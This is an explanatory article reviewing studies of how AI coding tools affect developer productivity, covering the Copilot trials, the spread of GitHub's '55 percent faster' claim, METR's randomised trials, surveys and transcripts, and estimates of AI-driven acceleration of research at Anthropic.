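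Cui and colleagues compared everyone who was invited to use Copilot with everyone who was not, because the keen developers who chose to use it may have been more productive anyway. They then scaled up the difference to allow for the invited developers who had not used it. In the first 29 weeks at Microsoft, invited developers completed 3.9 percent more pull requests. Over those weeks, Copilot use averaged only about 18 percentage points higher among invited developers than among the others. If the whole difference in pull requests came from that additional 18 percent of developers, their own gain was 3.9 / 0.18, or about 22 percent.

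The scaling magnifies the noise just as much. A standard error measures how far an estimate is likely to be off by chance, and a 95 percent interval extends about two standard errors either way. For the 3.9 percent difference the standard error was 3.8 points, and for the scaled-up 22 percent it was 22 points, so the true effect could easily have been zero. The researchers got a more precise estimate for Microsoft, a gain of 27.4 percent with a standard error of 12.9 points, by giving more weight to the weeks when the adoption gap was widest.

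Pull requests are a noisy measure, because Microsoft's developers completed none in most weeks. The estimated increases were 17.9 percent at Accenture and 54.0 percent at the manufacturer, and neither was statistically distinguishable from zero. Pooling the three companies' results gave an increase of 26.1 percent with a standard error of 10.3 percentage points, for a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 6 to 46 percent.

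The pooled 26 percent gain is less certain than the total sample size suggests. It weights each company by the precision of its estimate, which gives Microsoft about 64 percent of the weight and Accenture 30 percent. The manufacturer had more than three-fifths of the developers but gets only 6 percent, because its early and late teams had different access for only a few weeks. The pooled figure also leaves out an earlier Accenture trial, which the company abandoned after laying off 42 percent of the participants. That trial estimated a 39 percent fall in pull requests, with a standard error of 37 points. Including it lowers the pooled gain to 21.3 percent.

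The 26 percent gain applies to developers who started using Copilot. The effect of simply offering it, measured as the difference between invited and uninvited developers, was 4.7 percent across Microsoft and Accenture in the early months and was not statistically significant. Cui and colleagues warn against using the 4.7 percent figure for forecasts, because many more developers now use such tools.

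There was no sign that code got worse at Microsoft, where reviewers approved a somewhat larger share of pull requests. At Accenture, developers with Copilot ran nearly twice as many builds, which turn code into a working program, and the proportion that succeeded fell by about 17 percent. This may be because developers accepted suggestions and then ran builds to test them.

### Why newer developers gained more

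At Microsoft, developers with less than the median tenure, which was between two and four years, increased their pull requests by 39 percent, compared with 13 percent for longer-serving developers. Commits and builds showed the same pattern, but chance could explain the differences.

Part of the reason is that newer people used Copilot more. By the end of the study, 82 percent of them had tried it, compared with 72 percent of the longer-serving half, and they were more likely to keep using it. Cui and colleagues counted anyone who had ever tried Copilot as a user, so veterans who gave up after a week lowered their group's average. Newcomers also probably have more to look up, and autocomplete replaces some of that work.

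The other experiments give less clear results on experience. Peng and colleagues also found larger gains for less experienced programmers, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. At Google, senior engineers and those who code at least five hours a day seemed to gain more, but again the difference was not significant. At McKinsey, developers with under a year's experience sometimes took 7 to 10 percent longer with AI. These results may be compatible, because someone new to Microsoft is not necessarily new to programming. A recent hire with a few years' experience can usually tell whether a suggestion is right, which a beginner often can't do.

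### How 55 percent became a general claim

The number was accurate when GitHub first published it. GitHub's *Research*, a blog post of September 2022, gave the task (writing a web server), the two average times and the confidence interval. In December, GitHub (2022) announced the business version of Copilot with the statement that it "helps people code 55% faster", and left out the task and the interval.

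Thomas Dohmke, then GitHub's chief executive, widened the claim in *GitHub Copilot for Business is now available*. He wrote that Copilot had transformed productivity for more than a million people, "helping developers code up to 55% faster", and invited readers to imagine the benefits for a team of 10,000. "Up to" presents the figure as a maximum, but 55.8 percent was the average in the experiment.

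In October 2023 Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, told investors that "we're increasing developer productivity by up to 55%", according to Microsoft's transcript (2023). He presented time saved on a single exercise as a general gain in productivity. Peng and colleagues had also considered what a 55.8 percent gain might mean for the American economy if it applied to all 4.6 million computing and mathematical workers, but they presented this as an extrapolation.

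GitHub kept using the figure after it had better evidence. GitHub's *Research* (2024) repeats "up to 55% faster" in its opening paragraph, then reports a randomised trial at Accenture in which developers with Copilot opened 8.69 percent more pull requests. It also presents an 84 percent increase in successful builds as a sign of higher quality. Cui and colleagues probably analysed the same trial, and their figures suggest a less flattering explanation. If developers run nearly twice as many builds, the number of successful builds can rise sharply even while a larger share of builds fail.

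Michels and colleagues found in 2026 that most of the literature on AI coding productivity still cites the 55 percent figure.

### What the results imply for a whole job

The three laboratory studies measured speed on programming tasks, so Amdahl's law can turn their results into a rough gain for a whole project. With coding at 30 percent of the work, as before, they come out like this:

| Task | Time saved | Speed gain on the task | Gain for the whole project |
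|---|---|---|---|
| JavaScript web server, freelancers | 55.8 percent | 2.26 | 1.20 |
| Logging service, Google engineers | 21 percent | 1.27 | 1.07 |
| New code, McKinsey developers | 35 to 45 percent | 1.54 to 1.82 | 1.12 to 1.16 |
| Refactoring, McKinsey developers | 20 to 30 percent | 1.25 to 1.43 | 1.06 to 1.10 |
| Complex tasks, McKinsey developers | under 10 percent | under 1.11 | under 1.03 |

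The figure in each row holds only if all coding is like the task tested. This makes the web server result look better than it should, because few developers spend all their time writing toy servers.

The 26 percent increase in pull requests at the three companies comes from normal working weeks, with meetings and code reviews included, so it already reflects time that Copilot could not save. Cui and colleagues give this as one reason their estimate is much smaller than the web server result. The two results would agree if coding took up 37 percent of a developer's week and Copilot sped up all of it as much as it sped up the web server task.

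Completing 26 percent more pull requests doesn't necessarily mean finishing a product 1.26 times as fast. A project finishes 1.07 times as fast if only coding speeds up and coding is 30 percent of the work, and 1.26 times as fast if design, review and launch speed up as much as coding does. Demirer and colleagues later estimated that autocomplete led developers on GitHub to publish about 10 percent more releases, which is near the bottom of that range.

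## The METR trials: slower in early 2025, probably faster a year later

The Copilot researchers either timed people on a set exercise or counted the pull requests they completed at work. A set exercise may not be much like a developer's job, and a developer with AI can raise the count of pull requests by splitting the same work into smaller pieces. METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a non-profit research institute, tried to avoid both problems by timing experienced developers on their own tasks, which the developers had defined before learning whether they could use AI. Willison noted that the trial was a slight change of direction for METR, which had previously contributed to the reports OpenAI and Anthropic publish about new models.

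In METR's first trial, in early 2025, developers took longer with AI than without it. METR began a second trial that August, and this time AI seemed to make developers somewhat faster. But by then enough developers were refusing to work without AI that METR distrusts the result.

### Sixteen developers and 246 tasks

For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. On average they had worked on their project for five years and made 1,500 commits to it. Each listed tasks they wanted to do anyway, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and split the larger ones into pieces of two hours or less. METR paid them $150 an hour.

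The developers forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. Then a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on that task. If they could, they were free to choose any tool, or none if they thought AI wouldn't help. They mostly used Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the strongest coding models when the developers did most of the work. On the other tasks they could not use generative AI, including AI autocomplete. They recorded their screens and reported how long they spent, including any changes they made after a colleague reviewed the pull request. They finished 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without, at about two hours each.

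Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent. Afterwards they believed it had cut their time by 20 percent. In fact they took 19 percent longer when they could use AI, with a confidence interval of 2 to 39 percent.

The 19 percent is an adjusted figure. The plain averages showed a 34 percent increase, but the coin flips had happened to put slightly longer tasks in the AI group, 116 minutes on average against 106 by the developers' own forecasts. Becker and colleagues corrected for this with a regression:

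log *T* = α + β·*AI* + δ·log *F* + ε

*T* is the time a task took, *AI* is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 if not, *F* is the developer's forecast of the time without AI, and ε is random variation. Allowing AI multiplies the time by e^β, here 1.19. Including *F* removes much of the noise because the developers were fairly good at predicting which tasks would take long, although they were wrong about the effect of AI.

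Outside experts were further off. Becker and colleagues described the trial to 34 economists and 54 machine learning specialists and offered them money for accurate predictions. On average, the economists predicted that AI would cut completion time by 39 percent, and the machine learning specialists predicted 38 percent.

By contrast, the programmers who tested Copilot in 2022 underestimated their gain. Both groups guessed that AI had helped them moderately, but it had helped the Copilot group a great deal and slowed the METR group down. Two experiments don't establish a general pattern, but they are a good reason not to treat developers' estimates of their own speed as measurements.

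METR thought this gap between belief and measurement was a more reliable finding than the slowdown. In an essay on how it presented the trial, METR (2025) said it had considered leading with "Developers Overestimate Speedup". The confidence interval for the slowdown nearly reaches zero but lies far from all the developers' and experts' guesses. METR also expected the gap to appear in more settings than the 19 percent slowdown would. It still led with the slowdown, because that was what it had measured and it did not want to downplay a real result.

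### Where the time went

The slowdown is puzzling because nobody had to use AI. Developers who noticed that it was slowing them down could stop, so the average effect should have been no worse than zero. Becker and colleagues therefore count over-optimism among the causes. The developers kept using the tools because they believed they were saving time.

Some developers may also have accepted working more slowly because it was easier. One said that working with AI "felt like less effort", though another noticed no difference. After the trial, 69 percent kept using Cursor, which suggests that they valued something about it besides speed.

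The researchers had 143 hours of screen recordings labelled in intervals of about ten seconds to see how developers spent their time. They excluded recordings that were broken, didn't match the reported times or showed cheating, which left 84 hours covering 74 tasks. When developers could use AI, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting for the model and reviewing its output. They were also idle slightly more. Reviewing and cleaning up the AI's code took about 9 percent of their time and waiting took 4 percent, which together come to about 15 minutes of a 119-minute task, not counting the time spent on prompts.

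Developers rejected much of the code they reviewed, accepting fewer than 44 percent of Cursor's suggestions. One spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before he reverted everything and did it himself. Three-quarters said they read every line of AI code they used, so they were not vibe coding in the strict sense. Fifty-six percent often had to make major changes to the code.

The developers also had knowledge that the models lacked. One compared AI to a new contributor who puts the changes in the wrong place. Another said his team knew which odd line of code had to stay because of older data, and that this was hard to explain to a model. AI slowed developers more on the kinds of task they already knew well, but one who had never worked with Git hooks (scripts that run automatically when a developer saves or shares changes) thought AI had saved him three hours.

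Becker and colleagues considered 21 possible explanations for the slowdown. They found evidence for five: the developers' over-optimism about AI, their familiarity with the code, the size and complexity of the projects, unreliable AI output and the models' lack of unwritten knowledge about the projects. They found evidence against six and couldn't decide about the other ten. They call this analysis speculative, because the trial was too small to compare subgroups reliably.

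One unresolved explanation for the slowdown is that developers did more work when they had AI. They wrote 47 percent more code per hour of forecast work, but that difference could be due to chance. Developers who thought AI had led them to expand their tasks were slowed down less than the others, which counts against this explanation.

A follow-up experiment in METR's *Research Update* (2025) helps to explain why so much checking was necessary. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two of the projects without human help, and its code passed the original developers' tests 38 percent of the time. Researchers examined 15 of its pull requests closely and judged none ready to merge. The four that had passed the tests all lacked important tests of their own, and three of them had poor documentation.

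The researchers estimated that fixing one of these pull requests would take 42 minutes on average, while the original developers had needed about 78 minutes to do the whole task. On these figures, starting from the agent's draft should have saved time. But the researchers could see what was missing because they were comparing each draft with a finished human solution. A developer in the trial had no finished solution and had to find the faults first.

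Agents have since improved on this. According to METR's *Notes*, a March 2026 study found that project maintainers would reject roughly half of the test-passing pull requests by more recent agents. The tasks were different, so the comparison with the earlier result of none out of four is rough.

### Objections to the first trial

The sample of 16 developers is small, but each did some tasks with AI and some without, so the comparison doesn't depend on two groups of people being alike. Twelve of the 16 were slower with AI. The researchers also found a slowdown when they measured time differently. On the tasks with usable recordings, it was 25 percent by recording length and 24 percent by the developers' own reports.

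The small number of developers matters more when generalising to others. Becker and colleagues also calculated an interval that accounts for the possibility of drawing a different set of developers, and it was somewhat wider. The standard interval starts at only 2 percent, so a wider one could easily include no effect.

A second objection is that the participants had little practice. Only 44 percent had used Cursor before, and METR gave them just a short training session. Becker and colleagues found no signs of learning within the first 50 hours of use, and dropping each developer's first eight AI tasks made little difference. The paper reported that the one developer with more than 50 hours of experience worked about 25 percent faster with AI. After it appeared, a second developer told the researchers that he had misreported his experience and had used Cursor for over 100 hours. He had been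 slower with AI, and including his tasks reduced the gain for experienced users to about zero. The trial can't settle whether hundreds of hours of practice would help.

The strongest objection to the trial is that its projects were about ten years old on average, had more than a million lines of code and held contributions to high standards. The researchers accept this point and write that their results are compatible with large gains on small new projects or in unfamiliar code, where Karpathy and others reported their best experiences. The software engineer Sean Goedecke, in *METR's AI productivity study is really good*, praised the trial for using current tools when many other studies still relied on much older models.

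A participant raised a different problem in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*. He wrote that he had held back tasks that felt too important or too daunting to risk doing without AI, as well as large open-ended ones that were hard to describe in advance. A commenter replied that he seemed to be looking for reasons to dismiss the result. The participant also thought that anyone still citing the figure three months later would be making a mistake, and hoped that METR would publish a follow-up.

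### The second trial

METR started another trial in August 2025, a month after the paper came out. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes the same basic method, with a coin flip for each task. Ten of the original developers returned and 47 new ones joined, and together they worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 repositories. Some of the new developers' projects were smaller, newer and less mature. By this time many developers were using agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. METR paid $50 an hour, a third of the earlier rate.

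| Trial and group | Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval | Speed gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | 19 percent more | 2 to 39 percent more | 0.84 |
| Late 2025, returning | 10 | 18 percent less | 38 percent less to 9 percent more | 1.22 |
| Late 2025, new | 47 | 4 percent less | 15 percent less to 9 percent more | 1.04 |

METR (2026) reports these results as changes in time, so "a speedup of -18%" for the returning developers means they took an estimated 18% less time. The minus sign is easy to misread, and some reviews of the research have reported a second slowdown. The estimates suggest a speedup, although each interval includes zero.

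*METR’s developer productivity research* (2026), a blog post by a critic of such studies, complains that people made the opposite mistake by citing the 18 percent as a new finding. The post correctly notes that METR had said its data were too compromised to give a reliable figure. METR thinks it likely that AI was speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year before, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" for how much more.

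The figures for the two years aren't a clean before-and-after comparison, because the 19 percent slowdown covers all 16 original developers and the 18 percent speedup covers only the ten who came back. The confidence intervals also overlap, as both include increases of 2 to 9 percent in the time taken.

The new recruits' result counts slightly against the idea that mature code was the main reason for the first slowdown. If it had been, the recruits, who worked on smaller and newer projects, should have gained more than the returning developers, but they seem to have gained less. The difference may be due to chance or to which people and tasks ended up in the trial.

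### The tasks that developers kept back

Between 30 and 50 percent of the developers told METR that they had not submitted some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One said he avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take him 20 by hand, because it would be painful if they were randomly assigned to be done without AI. Another compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber.

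An invented example shows how this affects the estimate. A developer has ten tasks that would each take her 100 minutes by hand. Six are bug fixes in code she knows well, and AI cuts each to 95 minutes. The other four are tedious rewrites of old tests, and AI cuts each to 50 minutes. With AI, all ten take 770 minutes instead of 1,000, a saving of 23 percent.

If she submits all ten, and enough people like her do the same, the trial will find a saving of roughly that size. But she doesn't want to rewrite the tests by hand, so she submits only the six bug fixes and does the other four tasks with AI outside the trial. The researchers randomise the tasks correctly, time everything accurately and find a saving of 5 percent. That is correct for the submitted tasks, but randomisation only makes the two groups of submitted tasks comparable with each other, and they may still differ from the rest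 of her work.

The same thing happens with people. More developers than before said they wouldn't do half of their work without AI, even when METR paid them for tasks they had chosen themselves. The developers who expected the most from AI were therefore the most likely not to take part. METR thinks this was mainly because developers had come to expect more from AI, though the lower pay probably contributed.

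Some developers also dropped tasks after the coin flip. They were less likely to finish a task if they had to do it without AI, and one finished none of the tasks assigned without AI. If the unfinished tasks were the hard ones, the remaining tasks without AI were easier than they should have been, which would make AI look less useful than it is.

The tasks that developers kept back probably did have larger gains than the rest, though smaller than the developers imagined, so the bias may not be small. In the first trial, developers misjudged how much AI helped them, but they were right about which tasks it helped more. AI didn't slow them down on tasks where they had forecast savings of a third or more, and the slowdown grew as their forecasts became less optimistic.

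For these reasons METR thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound for the people who took part. It says that the problem seems to affect a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the bias, but that the missing people are the heaviest users of AI and so may be the most interesting.

METR also raised a problem that could make the gain look bigger than it is. Some developers said they now attempted different kinds of work because agents were good at them. On work that a developer would not have bothered to do by hand, the speed gain is larger than the value gain.

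### Several agents at once

Agents also made it hard to measure how long a task took. In the first trial, most developers worked on one task at a time and watched Cursor do it. By late 2025, some would start an agent and do unrelated work until it finished, and they told METR they weren't sure how much time to record.

Suppose a developer has three tasks that would each take an hour by hand. She starts an agent on each one at the same time, moves between them answering questions and correcting mistakes, and finishes all three in an hour. If she records the time from start to finish, each task took an hour, and AI seems to have saved nothing. If she divides the hour among them, each took 20 minutes, and AI made her three times as fast. The second answer is closer to what she gained, but it depends on her noticing how she split her attention. The developers in the first trial didn't notice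 whether AI had made them faster or slower.

The problem gets worse if she fills the waiting time with a task from the group without AI. Interruptions lengthen that task, which makes working by hand look slower than it is.

METR considered this problem less serious than the missing tasks, but it concerns the way of working that advocates of agents believe will produce tenfold gains. A trial that times one task at a time can miss gains from doing several at once.

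### How much the gain varies between developers

METR published the data, and others have used them to look for large gains that an average might hide. The blogger TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, combined the returning and new developers and found that AI cut task time by about 6 percent overall. The estimate was 12 percent for tasks that developers expected AI to shorten by at least an hour, and 5 percent for the rest. This fits the first trial, where developers also overestimated the time AI would save but ranked the tasks in roughly the right order.

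TFD then estimated a separate effect for each developer. The one with the largest gain took about 25 percent less time with AI, making them 1.33 times as fast. The statistical model pulls each person's estimate toward the group average. This is sensible when some people did only a few tasks, but it could hide someone exceptional.

Finally, TFD made a rough guess at what the trial would have found if no tasks or developers had been held back. It assumes that half of the tasks and half of the developers are missing, that the missing tasks benefit 7 points more than the observed ones (the gap between the two kinds of task), and that the missing developers all resemble the best one in the data. Ordinary developers then come out at 9.5 percent, the average of 6 and 13, and the missing developers at 28.5 percent, the average of 25 and 32. The midpoint of those two results is 19 percent, and TFD's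 more exact calculation gives 20 percent, a 1.25-fold gain.

TFD chose values that lean toward large gains and says that the exercise can't truly correct for missing data. Half is also a generous reading of what the developers said, because METR reported that 30 to 50 percent of developers held back some tasks, not that half of all tasks were held back. But assuming that missing developers are no better than the best observed one could be too cautious if the most enthusiastic people never signed up.

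The same kind of arithmetic can test the tenfold claim. Suppose the participants withheld half of their work, measured by how long it would take by hand, and AI made them ten times as fast at all the withheld work, as the developer with the 20-hour tasks described. They save 6 percent on the half they submitted. Work that would take 100 hours by hand then takes 47 hours for the submitted half and 5 for the withheld half, or 52 hours in total, which is a 1.92-fold gain. Withheld tasks could therefore hide a gain much larger than METR measured, but they could hardly hide a tenfold gain in these developers' total work. The calculation doesn't cover people who refused to take part, or gains from running several agents that the developers failed to record.

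### METR's new designs and a later pilot

METR listed six ways to continue, each with a drawback. It could run shorter, more intensive trials, possibly with higher pay, so that people follow the rules. It could also randomise developers instead of tasks, with each person using AI for everything or for nothing. Nobody would then need to hold back particular tasks, and researchers could compare what people got done in a whole week, which would help with the problem of developers running several agents at once. But METR expects this design to worsen the bias in who takes part, because a developer who dislikes doing half her work without AI will dislike doing all of it that way even more. Such a trial would also need many more people to detect the same effect.

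The other options don't take AI away from people. METR could study records of AI use. In February 2026 one of its researchers examined 5,305 transcripts of METR technical staff working with Claude Code, to see whether the transcripts could be used to put an upper limit on the gains. METR could also ask developers, which it has since done in a survey, or test what agents can do alone. The last option is to give everyone the same task, as Peng and colleagues did with their web server. That stops people from choosing which tasks to submit, but it again raises the question of whether the task is typical.

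The critic who objected to people citing the 18 percent figure doubts that anyone can now run a practical controlled experiment, because everyone uses AI. He also thinks such trials cover only a narrow part of software delivery, since they follow independent contributors doing single tasks and leave out teams maintaining a product together.

METR partly avoided the first problem by giving every participant AI. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, published on 30 November 2026, describes a pilot in which two METR researchers randomly assigned participants to one of two Anthropic models, the newer Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Each participant had eight hours of active working time to make the same program run faster. The program was a script for fine-tuning, which means giving an AI model further training for a particular purpose. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours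 to reach the level that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, so they were 1.8 times as fast.

The design removes several weaknesses of the earlier trials. Nobody has to work without AI, nobody chooses which tasks to submit, and everyone spends the same amount of time. The result is larger than any average effect METR had measured by comparing work with and without AI. It also fits with the fast progress that *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports from METR's tests of the models themselves.

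But the 1.8 compares a newer model with an older one, so the pilot can't confirm or refute a tenfold gain over working by hand. The task also suits AI well, because an agent can measure a program's running time after every change and keep trying to lower it. The twelve tests in the web server experiment were a similar measure. The million-line projects in the first trial had no such measure, because a human reviewer had to decide whether the work was good enough.

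## What developers and AI laboratories report about themselves

Few developers will now give up AI for an experiment, so the easiest way to find out how it affects their work is to ask them. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers and 129 academics and doctoral students. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. When METR asked the same people how much more valuable their work had become, the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording of the question.

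Both figures are far below tenfold. They may still be too high, because the developers in METR's early-2025 trial believed AI had made them faster when it had made them slower.

### Speed and value in the same week

Gains in speed can be much larger than gains in value when people use AI for work they would not otherwise have done. METR gives the example of an academic who uses AI to make a small website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. If she spends a tenth of her week on it and does everything else unaided, the same work would have taken her 0.9 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9 weeks without AI, so she can truthfully report a 3.9-fold speed gain. But if the website is worth twice as much as what she would have done in those hours, her week is worth only 0.9 + 0.1 × 2 = 1.1 times as much as it would have been without AI.

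A person's answer to a question about speed therefore depends on which tasks they have in mind. AI saved this academic no time on the tasks she would have done anyway. METR suspects that people in earlier surveys thought of the tasks they now do with AI, which overstates the gain because people shift toward work that AI does quickly. Such answers can also understate the gain if AI makes a valuable task possible for the first time. METR had expected a larger difference between the answers about speed and those about value.

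Value is harder to estimate than speed. METR asked people how many months they would have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's, and what fraction of that value they would have produced without AI. Someone who answers "two months" to the first question should answer "half" to the second, but the two sets of answers disagreed noticeably. METR also asked how many copies of the respondent, all working without AI, a team would need to replace that person. It expected larger numbers here, because several people lose time coordinating, but the answers were not clearly larger.

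In answer to identically worded questions, respondents put their value gain at 1.3-fold in March 2025 and 2-fold in March 2026, and expected 2.5-fold by March 2027. METR's first trial, which took place around March 2025, found developers 0.84 times as fast with AI. If respondents overstated their 2026 gain by the same factor as their 2025 gain, the actual 2026 gain was about 1.3-fold. This correction is crude, because the trial involved other people working on unusually large and mature projects, and the error may have changed since. The result is close to the 1.25-fold gain that TFD calculated from METR's second trial.

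### The people who claimed tenfold

METR read in detail the responses of the seven people who gave answers of tenfold or more on at least two of the value questions. Two of them had published work that METR could look at, and it was confident that both had overstated their gain, or at least that none of the enormously more valuable work was visible from outside. It was suspicious of two others because their descriptions of what agents had done didn't fit its own sense of what agents can do. One respondent did seem to have agents doing an impressive amount of productive work, though METR thought the gain was more in speed or quantity than in value. METR had too little information to judge the other two.

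METR could not confirm a tenfold value gain for anyone in the survey, though it also could not rule one out in every case, because a person's most valuable work may be private and METR's view of what agents can do is a judgement.

METR's own staff reported the smallest value gains of any group. METR leans toward the explanation that its staff know about the earlier gap between believed and measured gains and correct for it. They may also overcorrect, or do work that AI helps less. People who used AI more, had more experience with it or worked at startups reported larger gains.

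METR's survey sample is not representative of programmers. METR recruited people through GitHub, university and conference directories, X and its staff's contacts, and only about 2 percent of those it emailed responded. People who finish a long survey about AI have probably thought about the subject more than most, or hold stronger views on it. Half of the respondents regularly used Claude Code.

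METR also asked what people would give up to keep their AI tools for a month, and the median answer was 29 percent of their salary. This suggests that they found the tools useful, but the question was hypothetical, some people named more than their whole salary, and METR used a language model to estimate what respondents earned. An employee might also pay to keep a tool that makes work more pleasant but not more productive.

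### What Anthropic reports about its own staff

Anthropic has published more about its own productivity than most companies. Huang and colleagues (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers for *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic*. On average, respondents estimated that AI made them about 50 percent more productive. Anthropic also counted 67 percent more merged pull requests per engineer per day after its engineers adopted Claude Code.

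The count appears to support the estimate, but there was no comparison group, and the pull requests may have become smaller. Staff also said that 27 percent of their Claude-assisted work would not have been done otherwise. Some of that work will have been valuable, and some will have been less valuable, like the dashboard.

Anthropic has also surveyed staff for its system cards, which describe the abilities and risks of new models. A large enough gain among its researchers would be a sign that AI was beginning to speed up its own development. According to METR, the surveys for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 had fewer than 20 participants each, and the survey for a later model, Mythos, polled 130 people on Slack. In one of the system cards, heavy users reported a median gain of 2-fold and a mean of more than 3-fold. The mean was higher because a few people gave very high answers, which have a large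 effect in such a small sample.

METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and concluded that the survey cited in it provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. METR objected to the survey's sample size, its coarse questions and their framing. It has since recommended that laboratories ask about value instead of speed, and that they ask managers or people who study productivity, who may be less biased than engineers judging themselves.

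The figures have grown since then. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, examines Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Faster coding could not produce such a rise if the rest of a researcher's job were a strict bottleneck. By Amdahl's law, someone who used to spend half her time coding could at most double her output. An eightfold increase means that AI has sped up the other work too, or that people now do less of it for each line of code, perhaps because the extra lines are worth less. The amount of merged code isn't enough to tell which. Kwa gives his own estimate of the gain as a personal opinion and says others at METR disagree.

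Anthropic's economists give some evidence that the rest of the job is still a limit. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August 2026 interactive agents were working six hours for every hour worked by an employee. The company was producing more code per person, closing more sales per representative and processing more contracts. Individual employees' output rose as they adopted new tools, so the increase didn't come only from hiring more productive people, though employees may have adopted the tools just when they had more work to do.

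Someone has to decide what the agents do and judge whether they did it well, so six agent hours per employee hour does not make an employee seven times as productive. Wilmers and colleagues call human attention the bottleneck. Even for employees in non-technical jobs, reading everything their agents wrote would take half the working week. Many instead build tools to track what their agents are doing.

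### What the transcripts show

Records of people working with an agent avoid some of the problems of asking them how much it helped. A METR researcher examined 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven METR staff produced in January 2026. The researcher had the language model GPT-5 estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed to produce the successful results by hand, then divided this by the time each person had spent, counting every ten-minute period in which they typed at least one message. METR estimates that the seven people saved time by factors of between about 1.5 and 13 on the work they did with Claude Code.

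The person at the top of the range typically ran more than two agents at once, while the others mostly ran one. That fits the argument that large gains come from supervising several agents.

But the 13-fold figure covers only selected work, and the researcher calls such figures a soft upper limit on the real gain. People use Claude Code for tasks they expect it to do well, so the transcripts leave out meetings and other work that AI doesn't speed up. Someone who spends four hours on work that goes four times as fast and four hours in meetings does 20 hours' worth of work in eight, a 2.5-fold gain. With the same schedule, the person with the 13-fold figure would have a 7-fold gain.

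Some of the remaining gain went to work of little value. One staff member judged in retrospect that about three and a half of eight pull requests would not have existed without AI. Those accounted for 47 percent of the estimated time to do all eight by hand. If they were worth nothing, that person's gain was only about half as large as it looked. Any value they had would make the correction smaller.

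GPT-5's estimates were probably too high as well. They were typically within a factor of two or three of the 34 human estimates the researcher checked them against, but most were longer. GPT-5 tended to count a task as successful if the user left without complaining. It also estimated how long a generic engineer would take, whereas the staff specialise in the work they do and would have been quicker. When several of the staff estimated their own time savings on the same work, they all gave lower figures than those from the transcripts.

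The measure of time spent may also leave out reviewing. Someone who reads an agent's code for 20 minutes without typing may add nothing to the recorded time, which would make the gain look larger. This matters most in comparisons with vibe coding, where nobody reads the code and the recorded time is more accurate.

### The case that gains are now large

The survey and the transcripts date from early 2026, and models have improved a lot since. METR measures this improvement with a "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes in half its attempts. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. In November 2026 Kinniment and colleagues reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks, and found that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. Models now usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on its coding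 and optimisation tasks.

This is good evidence that the spring estimates are out of date. METR's pilot also suggests they are, because Opus 4.6, the slower of the two models it compared, was already available during the survey.

These tests compare a model working alone with a person working alone, so they don't measure how much more a person gets done with a model. The tasks also differ from most jobs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that they are self-contained and well specified, and that a two-hour task is one a new hire or freelancer could finish in two hours. Someone who already knows the project, like the developers in METR's first trial, might need much less time.

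METR staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal records and interviewing about 15 employees for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its previous pace. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), they were confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain this speedup, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

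The estimate ranges from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4-fold when models from other laboratories are included. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the conclusion properly. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how Anthropic said publicly in August that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research, while METR calculated from the private version of the same report that one important indicator implied 1.97. METR had no obvious wish for a high number, and *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that its team had not expected substantial acceleration.

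AP (2026) reported the result as Anthropic "developing its artificial intelligence systems around twice as quickly" as a year before. This describes the pace of model improvement rather than staff productivity, which could have risen by much more. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reasons backwards from the doubling to argue that it probably did. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

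Models improve partly because companies train them with more computing power and partly because researchers find better methods. If only the methods are improving faster, they have to speed up by more than the total does, and Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 times. Finding better methods in turn takes both researchers' labour, *L*, and computing power for experiments, *C*. She assumes that these matter equally, so that progress is proportional to

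√(*L* × *C*)

If *C* stays the same, making progress *g* times as fast takes *g*² times as much labour, so her range of 2 to 3 times as fast takes 4 to 9 times as much. Good ideas also get harder to find as research speeds up, and she thinks that after several months of faster progress, the labour gain needed today may be about 10-fold. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about 12-fold from the company's internal models.

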